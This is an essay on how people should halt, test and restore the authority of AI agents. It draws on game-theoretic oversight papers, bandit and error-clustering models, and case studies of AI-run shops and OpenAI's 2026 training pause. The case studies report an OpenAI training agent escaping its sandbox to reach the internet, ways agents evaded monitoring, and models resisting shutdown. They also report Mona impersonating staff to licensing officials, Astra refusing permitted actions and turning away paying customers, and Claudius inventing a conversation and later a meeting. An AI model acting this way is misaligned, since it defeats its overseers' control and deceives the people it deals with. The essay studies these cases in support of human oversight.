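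*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent very unsure of itself would defer so often that it would be of little use. But some uncertainty is essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent with none will disable the switch if the person is not fully rational.

If the owner halts the agent after every unlucky week, she will often be wrong, and an agent that takes her mistakes into account will have less reason to consult her. She can preserve that reason by stopping the agent only when the evidence meets a standard she set in advance. Early losses should also make the agent less sure of its plans. If it is still 95% confident after a month of bad results, she should limit its powers sooner than she otherwise would.

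The result weakens if the agent has another way to learn what she wants, because it might disable the switch and find out for itself before deciding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses this condition, which the original paper also recognised. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that an agent with a mistaken prior about a person's wishes may ignore a correction it needs.

An agent that obeys every order could also be hard to stop if it has made itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt set three conditions to prevent this. The agent must shut down when told to, it must ensure that the person asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and a shutdown must leave the person no worse off, on average, than they would be under a neutral outcome. They prove that an agent meeting all three will not harm the person on average. A shop agent that holds the only copy of the supplier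 passwords would fail the third condition, so the owner should keep a copy.

### When the agent sees what the overseer cannot

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files with an agent's help. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is the older or newer type. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

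| Computer | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the overseer learns nothing about the code. Her best policy is then to refuse when the computer runs version 1.0 and approve when it runs version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. This works because the older code is fairly safe on either computer, and she can infer from a pause that the code is newer. So even an agent that shares her aims exactly, and is helping a perfectly rational person, should sometimes act without permission.

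If the agent could tell her which type of code it had, she could decide correctly every time and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can report everything it sees can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable, and they construct cases in which one extra message makes the agent defer far less often, and others in which the agent defers less because the person has become better informed.

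An owner reviewing a poor start should therefore be careful about judging her agent by how often it asked permission, because acting alone may have been the right choice given what it knew. She can reduce the need for it to act alone by requiring a full report with each proposal, including details such as the stock level, the price and the reason for the order. The model assumes that reviewing proposals takes her no time or effort and that she and the agent interact only once, so it doesn't show how many of these reports she should read.

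*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an interaction that continues over time, with a penalty for using the person's attention and no private information on either side. At each step, the agent acts or asks, while the person trusts or oversees. A person who oversees can change an action only if the agent has asked. If the two share a measure of success, and the person gains nothing merely from being asked, the agent never benefits from acting alone in a way that harms the person. This guarantee weakens gradually as their values diverge. If their valuations of any course of action differ by at most some amount, a switch from asking to acting is certain to help the person only when the agent gains more than twice that amount.

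In their main test, Overman and Bayati trained two language models, one playing the agent and the other the human, on office and household tasks. The instructions were vague, such as a request to place a trade that didn't say how much to buy. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The test shows that such models can learn to coordinate when they receive the same reward and researchers have labelled the risks. It doesn't show that an agent would ask a tired shop owner as reliably.

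### Making a question informative

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a person and an AI agent who each know something the other doesn't, with a penalty for asking questions. The person knows how much she cares about each outcome, and the agent knows whether its proposal is sound. In one example, a chief executive with no technical background oversees a coding agent that wants to rewrite a company's login system. The agent has read the code and knows whether the change would expose a fault that locks customers out.

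A sound change is worth 430 to her and a faulty one costs 840. She thinks that 30% of such changes are faulty, so she expects:

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49

This is positive, so she would approve the change. If she treats the agent's question as a formality, she will approve the change even if the agent asks. The agent foresees this and doesn't ask, since a question takes up 100 in time and attention. The faulty change goes ahead, although the agent knew about the fault and she would have stopped the change had she known about it.

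The failure disappears if both understand that the agent asks only when it has found a fault. The question itself then tells her to stop the change. The agent isn't sure that she values reliability enough to do so, and puts the chance at 50%. Asking is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 100/840, or 12%. Compared with never asking, the average gain is:

0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96

Needless questions reduce this gain. Each one costs 100 and, half the time, stops a sound change worth 430. If the agent also asked about a fraction f of its sound changes, the gain would be about 96 − 220f, or zero when f is about 44%. A company that makes its agent ask about everything after a bad month could therefore end up worse off than if the agent never asked.

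In this model, however, a poor start can improve oversight by making the chief executive a little more suspicious, provided that the agent wants what she wants. If she doesn't treat a question as a warning, she will stop a change only when she puts the chance of a fault above 34%. Her current estimate of 30% is just below that. If an early failure raised it to 40%, she would expect to lose 78 from a typical change and would stop any that the agent asked about. The agent would then have a reason to ask about the faulty ones.

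A misaligned agent would not ask for approval, and in this game she cannot stop a change made without it, so she would need software that blocks unapproved changes.

Even a calibrated agent, whose stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, faces a conflict when its freedom depends on that confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) shows that an agent cannot always take the best action, report its confidence accurately and act without approval, if the overseer sets a meaningful safety standard and the tasks are uncertain. For instance, a shop owner might let her agent act alone only when it is at least 90% confident. If its best plan has an 80% chance of success, the agent must ask for approval, choose a safer but poorer plan, or overstate its confidence. Raising the bar to 95% after a bad month gives the agent more reason to overstate, so the owner should also compare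 its past confidence with its results.

*The Confidence Game* examines users who face agents that may misreport in this way. A user should delegate after a report of low confidence only if the agent is very able and she isn't almost certain that it is honest. If she knew the agent was honest, the report would mean that the task was hard.

### Where real agents depart from the models

All these models assume that the agent chooses whatever best serves some consistent set of aims. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not, since their preferences can change with context or be circular. They argue that this strengthens their warning about universal trust, because a condition that is hard to meet for a transparent, rational agent will be even harder to meet for an opaque one. The same argument doesn't support the off-switch result, which is reassuring only if the agent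 weighs its own uncertainty. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites research in which unfinished tasks led some frontier models to resist shutdown. An owner should therefore test the switch by stopping her agent in the middle of ordinary jobs.

The models also depend on payoffs that overseers rarely know. In the coding example, the chief executive approves a change with a 30% risk of a fault because she puts the loss from a fault at 840, which makes her threshold 34%. If the loss were actually 1,200, the threshold would be 26% and she should stop the change. Before relying on a threshold, an overseer should recalculate it with the highest and lowest losses she considers plausible. If her decision changes, she should choose the limit that does less damage if she is wrong.

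In Tong's game, the quality of the agent's proposals is fixed at the start, so a single revealing failure can permanently settle how good they are. Real agents change when someone edits them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can also become inappropriate while the agent stays the same, for example because a security control has failed or conditions have moved outside those of the original tests.

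The owner can allow for this by attaching conditions to each power. She might let the agent order up to $500 of stock a week as long as it runs on the model she tested, buys from the suppliers on her list and works with a till that records every sale. If any of these conditions fails, the agent goes back to only recommending orders, even if it made a profit that week.

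## Pausing an agent and restoring its authority

If the shop owner wrongly keeps an agent, she will learn of her mistake from further losses, but if she wrongly halts it, she will get no further results that could reveal the error.

Of 1,000 agents drawn from her prior, about 36 fall below the removal threshold of minus 100 dollars a week after four weeks. If their owners halt all 36, about 14 of them will have been only unlucky, with a true ability above minus 100. About 137 agents whose true ability is below minus 100 will go on trading, but their owners will remove many of them within the year. The 14 unlucky agents will stay halted unless someone arranges to test them.

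A company is unlikely to notice from its own files that it halted an agent by mistake. Every halted agent has a bad record up to the day it stopped and no record afterwards, so every halt looks correct.

### The two-armed bandit

Economists and statisticians study this problem as a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, a player chooses between a machine with a known average payout and one whose payout she can learn only by playing it. For the shop owner, the known machine is a manager who breaks even, and the unknown one is the agent.

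Suppose the agent would either earn 100 dollars a week more than the manager or 100 less, and 50 weeks remain. Let p be the probability that it is the better of the two. If the owner had to choose for a single week, she would need p to be above 50%. But if four weeks of trading would settle the question, a trial is worthwhile when:

100 × 50 × p > 100 × 4 × (1 − p), or p > 0.074

A good agent would earn the extra 100 dollars in all 50 weeks, while a bad one would cost her only the four weeks of the trial. With the shop's usual noise of 300 dollars a week, four weeks would not be enough to tell which kind she has, so the probability she needs rises to about 23%.

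An owner who follows such a rule will still halt some good agents permanently. Bad luck can push p below the cutoff, and p stops changing once she switches to the manager. She has no more reason to restart the agent in week 30 than in week 10, unless she has changed the agent, its costs have fallen, or she has found evidence elsewhere.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating delegation in this way. In their delegation bandit, a person repeatedly chooses whether to act herself or delegate, and learns from the result. In preliminary simulations, a standard method called Upper Confidence Bound moved towards the best choice. It gives each option a score and picks the highest. In a common version, where t is the number of the current round and n is the number of times the player has tried the option, the score is:

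average result + noise × √(2 ln t / n)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows slowly while an option goes unused, so the method eventually retries an option that did badly. Suppose the owner halts her agent after it loses an average of 200 dollars a week for 16 weeks. Under this rule, she would try it again for one week in week 36. If it lost 200 dollars in each trial, the next trials would come in weeks 44, 55 and 69. She would lose 800 dollars over the four trials, a modest price for a chance to correct a wrong halt.

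Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The owner can tolerate another bad week of sandwich orders, but she can't use the same schedule for an agent that might empty the bank account.

### Getting evidence during a halt

She can learn about a halted agent at little risk by giving it simulated work. But the simulator will have errors too. Suppose it misstates the agent's ability by a fixed amount, and her uncertainty about that amount has a standard deviation of 60 dollars a week. A hundred simulated weeks would then be as informative as 20 real ones. If the simulated weeks averaged zero, her estimate after the first bad month would rise from minus 62 dollars to minus 24. Even a million simulated weeks would be no more informative than 25 real ones, because running the simulator for longer doesn't correct its errors.

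Alternatively, the agent can propose an order every Monday while a manager runs the shop. At the end of the week, the owner compares what the agent's order would have earned with what the manager's order did earn. Both orders are judged on the same week, so much of the luck cancels out. This works well for stock, because the till shows how many sandwiches customers wanted, unless the shop sold out. As with replays, it works badly for prices.

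She could get real results on a small budget by letting the agent run a tenth of the shop. If the agent's luck comes mostly from wholesale prices, gains, losses and noise all shrink to a tenth, so she learns as much in a week as she would from the whole shop, for a tenth of the expected loss. If its luck comes from individual customers, the noise shrinks only to about a third, and she needs ten weeks to learn what she would learn from the whole shop in one. The trial then limits how much she can lose in any week, but her expected loss over the ten weeks is the same as in one week with the whole shop.

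Overseers who give an agent a small budget also learn more about its ability than about its values. An agent that would steal 50,000 dollars may have no interest in stealing 50, so ten honest weeks with a small budget are weak evidence that the agent can safely be given the bank account.

### When one error leads to another

In the bandit model, time alone is no reason to restore an agent's authority. Time can be a reason if the agent's errors come in clusters and the danger fades between them. Yan and colleagues model this case for an agent working on a single long project.

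An agent can make a state error, which is a false belief about the project, or an action error, which is an action it cannot or should not take. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a login step was missing, although the code in front of it contained that step. A false belief like this can stay in the agent's working notes and mislead it again.

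The model is a Hawkes process, which statisticians also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The current rate of errors of type i is:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

Here μᵢ is the baseline rate, and the sum runs over all past errors, each of type j at time s. The function φᵢⱼ is how much an error of type j adds to the rate of type i, and it shrinks with time since the error. Yan and colleagues assume that checking the agent's work lowers these rates.

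Suppose the shop's agent makes 0.1 errors a day in quiet times, and each error adds 0.5 to the daily rate, an effect that fades by 63% a day. The rate is 0.6 a day immediately after an error and falls to about 0.125 after three days without another. If an error costs 400 dollars, including the further errors it tends to cause, and a person costs 80 dollars a day more than the agent, the owner should take over whenever the rate is above 0.2. She would take over after an error and hand the work back after about 1.6 quiet days. After two errors in quick succession, she would wait about 2.3 days.

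### Do past errors predict later ones?

Yan and colleagues tested the idea on two existing datasets. The first, AgentLogs, contains sessions of coding agents on GitHub. They used 163 sessions from five projects, with 161 errors, and kept 78 sessions containing 52 errors for testing. The second, ODCV-Bench, contains tasks in which an agent's goals conflict with its constraints. Its 950 runs, by 12 models, included 9,017 decisions to score, of which 270 were failures such as a command with a missing argument.

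For each set, they fitted one model that used the history of errors and one that did not. Both accounted for circumstances such as the type of AI model. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to records not used to fit them. They measured the gain as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in nats.

| Records | What the model predicts | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
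|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | When errors occur | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs | When they occur and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A gain of 10 nats means the timing of the test errors was about 23,000 times more probable under the model with history, but only about 20 times at the lower end of the interval.

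The evidence is weaker than those ratios make it seem. Only eight of the 78 test sessions in AgentLogs had more than one error, and the history made predictions slightly worse in one of the five projects. Yan and colleagues had already explored the data with a smaller test set of 26 sessions, where the 95% intervals included zero. An AI assistant may also have mislabelled some errors. Yan and colleagues describe the labels, which came from "contextual assistant review", as provisional. The intervals don't account for possible labelling errors or the earlier exploration.

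Errors can also cluster without one causing another, because some tasks are harder than others. If the agent is building on its own false notes, a person can correct them and soon hand the work back. If the task is too hard for the agent, it will start failing again as soon as it returns, however long the pause. The overseer could find out which is the problem by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same task with clean notes.

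### A rule for switching control

Yan and colleagues then ask when a person should take control and when she should return it. In their model, the AI either works alone or makes suggestions while a person directs the project and decides how carefully to check them. The overseer weighs good progress and a good final result against the labour, checking, instability and handovers involved.

The overseer sets a rate for handovers but doesn't choose their exact timing. Each switch happens at random, after an average wait of 1 divided by the rate. Yan and colleagues point out that this describes the sustained sharing of work, not the emergency stop that a critical incident might require.

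A policy was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated project. Its inputs were the project's quality and a set of running counts that rise by one with each error and fade at different speeds. It had no access to the true error rate. In the illustrated run, the policy became more likely to take over after errors. During quiet spells under human control, it checked less and became more likely to hand the work back.

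When the AI started in control, the learned policy scored −93.6 (higher is better), compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control. Without the fading counts, the same training method scored −97.2 from a human start, which is worse than the −96.0 for never handing over. An overseer who switches control based on a poor reading of the agent's history may therefore do worse than one who keeps control.

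The share of time under human control depended heavily on costs and on how strongly errors caused further errors.

| Change to the simulation | Human share if the AI starts | Human share if the person starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 58% |
| Errors cause half as many further errors | 1% | 5% |
| Errors cause 50% more further errors | 74% | 98% |
| Person's fixed cost 25% lower | 76% | Almost 100% |
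| Person's fixed cost 25% higher | 14% | 19% |
| Handover fee doubled | 43% | 82% |

The last row applies to halted agents. When handovers are difficult, an overseer keeps whichever arrangement she already has, so an agent that has lost control tends not to get it back. A company that wants to restore agents when the evidence supports it should make the handover easy, for example by keeping the agent's accounts and tools ready.

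Nobody has yet shown that the policy works on real agents. The simulator's designers chose how much checking helps, how fast the danger fades and how much harm each error does. They also assumed that the overseer notices every error at once, although a real one may discover a wrong order only when the invoice arrives. The AI stays the same throughout the simulation, and the policy does not include a way to estimate how able it is. An owner can therefore use the policy to judge when a cluster of errors has probably passed, but not whether the agent was good enough to begin with.

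### When good results should earn more freedom

The economics paper *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies how an employer should adjust a worker's freedom over time when the worker knows more than the employer about a project's chances and wants to pursue it for longer. The best rule gives the worker freedom up to a deadline, and each success extends the deadline. A worker who privately expects failure can stop earlier, but even an optimistic one has to stop at the deadline.

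Suppose the shop agent wants to look for wholesale customers. It would find one every four weeks on average in a good market and every 20 weeks in a poor one. The owner starts with a 50% probability that the market is good and wants to stop the search if that falls to 20%. Her first deadline should be about seven weeks away, and each new customer should extend it by about eight weeks. Guo shows that the employer has no reason to abandon such a rule partway through, which matters because an overseer may otherwise be tempted to grant one more extension.

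Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), in *Power Dynamics in Organizations*, treat freedom as a reward. In their model, only the agent knows when the project the employer prefers is available. To encourage honesty, the employer gives the agent more say in future decisions after it chooses that project, and less after it chooses the one it prefers itself. An honest agent will therefore lose power, just as a selfish one would, if the employer's project is unavailable for a long time. The arrangement eventually stops changing, so early bad luck can have permanent effects.

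The agent in *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) wants to adopt every project, including bad ones. The employer rewards restraint now by tolerating some bad projects later. She can't commit to this forever, and the agent's freedom eventually shrinks. The organisation becomes less flexible but wastes less money.

These last two models depend on the agent giving something up now for more freedom later, and it is unclear how many AI agents do that. Guo's deadline is easier to apply to AI agents, because the owner can justify each extension by what the success taught her about the market. She should also heed the warning in Li, Matouschek and Powell and check that the option she wanted was available before she narrows an agent's powers for not choosing it.

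### Executives who came back

Company boards sometimes restore a former chief executive to the job. *Boomerang CEOs* (Bingham, Hendricks and colleagues, 2020) compared 167 returning chief executives with several thousand others at large and mid-sized American companies. Companies led by the returning executives had annual stock returns about 10% lower than the others. One explanation is that markets, competitors and customers had changed while the executives were away.

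Selection could account for much of the gap. Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan (2011) found in *Former CEO Directors* that after a company performs extremely poorly, its board may rehire a former chief executive who is still a director. A company in such trouble might do badly under anyone. The fair comparison is with equally troubled companies that hired someone else, which a simple average across all companies doesn't provide. Boards also tend to rehire people who did well the first time, and some of that success was luck that won't recur.

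Most returning executives had left with good reputations, so they are a poor guide to an agent that lost its authority after a bad start. Bad luck probably contributed to that start, so the agent's results are likely to improve when it returns. If the owner halts the shop agent after its first bad month and restarts it unchanged, she should expect its next four weeks to be 138 dollars a week better than its first four, with about a 79% chance of at least some improvement. If she edited the instructions during the halt, she would probably credit the edit. She should compare the restored agent's results with her estimate of minus 62 dollars a week, not with the original average of minus 200.

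### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has restored authority in stages after a halt prompted by its agents' conduct rather than their results. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports the company's second halt in three months. The first followed a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then reviewed its paused research jobs one at a time and restarted those it judged safe. It also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs, much as the shop owner might begin with a small budget.

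On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how the agent instead found a gap in the filter that handles internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

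OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect it if it did. Only the first assumption failed. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, says that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed.

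OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses.

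OpenAI restored its research programme but not the agent that had caused the halt. 北京商报 reports that the company would not restart the affected run, even though the training already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI planned a new run with more measures to align the model.

The evidence for resuming training, as Reuters describes it, was about containment. Better containment makes an escape less likely to succeed, but it doesn't show that the next model will try less often. Reuters gives no figure for how often it tries, and doesn't say how many flaws the test agents found, what result they had to reach before training could resume or whether outsiders checked the repairs. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had separately found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in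 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that monitoring now covers all internal uses involving tools.

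The faster overseers can halt an agent, the less risky it is to restore one whose safety is still in some doubt, provided that the monitors work. People see very little of the activity those monitors check. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate that staff review less than 0.01% of the activity of AI agents inside frontier companies, although people still make the major decisions about whether to proceed. Before restarting an agent because its record is clean, overseers should plant known violations in the record and count how many the monitors catch.

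## AI-run shops that lost money and what their overseers did

Several real overseers have faced the shop owner's decision. Since 2025, Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has had agents run an office shop, a café, a boutique and a group of online businesses. The office shop and the café both started badly, and each time the overseers changed the agent and carried on.

### Project Vend

In the first of these experiments, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Unknown to Claudius, its email tool could not send real emails, and the wholesaler it wrote to was Andon Labs. It could waste the shop's money, but these limits gave it little chance to harm outsiders.

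The AI agent running the shop wasted money. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. It also gave away goods, issued discount codes to anyone who pressed for them and, for a time, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

A month of losses is weak evidence by itself, with a weight of only 0.31 in the example shop, but overseers can learn much more from individual decisions than from the accounts. A customer offered Claudius 100 dollars for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for 15 dollars, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Suppose a sound agent would miss such an offer 5% of the time and a weak one 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 10, compared with 2 for a losing week in the earlier example, so one missed sale raises the probability that the agent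 is weak from 20% to 71%.

Circumstances played a part in the losses. Anthropic's staff tried to make the agent, Claudius, misbehave, and it was charging three dollars for Coke Zero that was free from a nearby fridge. But a human manager facing the same customers and fridge would probably have responded when a customer pointed out the problem, and Claudius did not. It also repeated an error after being corrected, which is hard to attribute to bad luck. When an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then went back to offering them within days.

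The record fits low ability better than misalignment. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. That is a consistent bias, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claudius gave away stock knowing its overseers didn't want it to.

One episode fits none of the explanations well. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which someone had explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode began or ended. An overseer who looked only at profit would have missed it, but an unexplained failure like this is a good reason to deny an agent access to the bank account.

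Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but that most of the failures had clear fixes, such as better instructions, better business tools and a more capable model. It chose to improve the agent and continue.

### Why nobody can say what fixed the shop

Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December 2025. By then Anthropic had switched the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, track its customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for purchases itself, so a person had to approve each one.

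Anthropic thinks procedures were among the most useful changes. Its new instructions made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits. A second agent, which took over custom merchandise, also seems to have helped, partly because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

It is less clear that the AI manager, called Seymour Cash, helped. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An overseer who tracked only discounts and free items would have judged the appointment a success. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager.

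These judgements are plausible, but we can't confirm them from the sales figures. Anthropic kept changing the setup and describes no clear point where the first phase ended and the second began. It also opened machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco, while its staff gradually tired of haggling. If profits rose in a month that brought a new tool, a newer model and customers who haggled less, any of the three could have caused the rise. Some improvement was also likely even if nothing had changed, because results tend to improve after an unusually bad start.

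A simulator could separate the effects of four of the main changes (the model, the tools, the procedures and the manager). With each change either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, so running each one five times would take 80 simulated shops. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both the old and the new setup, but the reporters were trying to trick the agent, so their test provides little evidence about ordinary trading.

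Whether an overseer should treat the later Claudius as the same agent depends on what they want to predict. A new model calls for a new prior, so the tungsten losses are weak evidence of how well Sonnet 4.5 sets prices. But Claudius stayed eager to please through both upgrades, so its old record was still useful evidence of that trait. Claudius was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a member of staff pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. It also offered someone a security job at 10 dollars an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Both look like mistakes, and they happened while the shop's results were improving, so profit was a poor guide to whether the agent could safely hire people or sign contracts.

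### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs gave its next agents far more authority. The company signed a lease in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full control of the café there, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona's instructions were to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona hired baristas, who made the coffee and took instructions from it over Slack.

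The café opened in mid-April 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that about a month later, the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Landymore's headline described the agent as driving the café out of business, but a PYMNTS headline three days later described business as booming.

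Mona did some of the work well. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Its stock orders were much worse. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to replace fresh ones in sandwiches. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days forgot to order bread in time.

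Andon Labs attributed the café's losses partly to circumstances and partly to the model's low ability. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so the café might start to make a profit once those were over. The model could also keep only a limited amount of text in view, so it forgot what it had already ordered.

Ten separate orders to one supplier within 48 hours wasted 106 dollars in delivery fees, less than 1% of what the café had spent. The odd purchases were good evidence about Mona's memory but probably explain little of the loss. Set-up costs could explain much more. An owner should leave them out when she estimates how well an agent trades from week to week. They are also irrelevant to whether she should keep the café open, but they matter if she is considering a second one.

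If one-time set-up costs explained the café's early losses, the losses should shrink once those costs stop. There was no public date or milestone for when the café was expected to level out, which made it easy to keep waiting. In July, Andon Labs replaced the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the AI model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

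By then the café had been open for about 30 weeks, too long for the cost of opening to explain continuing losses. Sales also seem to have fallen. They averaged about 200 dollars a day in the first month, which ten customers could match only by spending 20 dollars each. Curious visitors may have raised the early sales. If so, the first month's figures overstated both the café's usual costs and its usual sales.

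If the café's results are as noisy as the example shop's, 30 weeks of them would get a weight of 0.77. Only about 17 of those weeks belong to the agent that runs on GPT-5.5, and those would get 0.65. The earlier weeks are still evidence about the café itself. Two quite different models have lost money there, which is reason to suspect the location, the rent or the competition. A human manager might fail there too, since she would need to bring in many more customers. At ten purchases a day, even flawless ordering would leave very little to pay for staff and ingredients.

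One loss may have been part of a plan. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, a digest of company news, mentions an event on which Mona lost money in return for exposure. That strategy can pay off later if the exposure brings in regular customers. The number of purchases in November gives little sign that it did, but one event is too small a test of the strategy.

Mona's conduct towards officials is more worrying than the eggs. PYMNTS reports that it impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, after reasoning about how the officials would respond. That reasoning makes it unlikely that Mona was simply confused about its identity. If Mona also knew that Andon Labs would object, this would be misalignment, but the reasoning does not show whether it knew. The overseers could explicitly forbid impersonation and then check every email Mona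 sends to officials. If Mona did it again, they should stop it from writing to officials, even if the shop was profitable that month.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs also opened a boutique in San Francisco in April 2026. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says the shop's agent, Luna, controlled the stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, and chose the two people who worked at the till. Luna had spent about $13,000 by the end of April.

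Spending alone should hardly change an overseer's estimate of Luna's ability, because even a good manager has to stock a new shop. To judge that ability, the overseer would need to know how much of the stock sold and at what margin. Claiming that the shop is doing well or badly based on the 13,000 dollars would repeat the mistake in the early headlines about the café.

*הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes an AI agent in San Francisco that fired a human employee. The power to choose staff deserves separate attention because firing someone is much harder to reverse than a bad order of candles, and it harms a person who never agreed to bear the experiment's risk. An owner could let an agent draw up the rota and recommend dismissals while a person makes the final decision.

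### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, is closer to a controlled comparison. Three models each started five real online businesses. Under the rules given in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales and had to deliver within 24 hours. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

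All 15 lost money. The spending in the table is revenue plus loss, and leaves out the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue, in dollars | Spending per business | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | 0 | 89 | 89 | 18 to 254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | 698 | 342 | 203 | 95 to 503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | 128 | 282 | 256 | 130 to 311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Faisal reports that it spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs attributed Astra's win to "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". But according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), the company thought Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than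 on data.

A short window favours inaction because costs come first. Suppose a business spends an amount I on its website and advertising and then earns g a day for T days. It does better than an idle business only when:

g × T > I

A business that spends 300 dollars has to earn about 94 dollars a day to recover the money in 77 hours, but only 3.33 dollars a day to recover it in 90 days. Almost all founders of successful companies have spent more than they have earned after three days, so the trial would have ranked them below an agent that did nothing.

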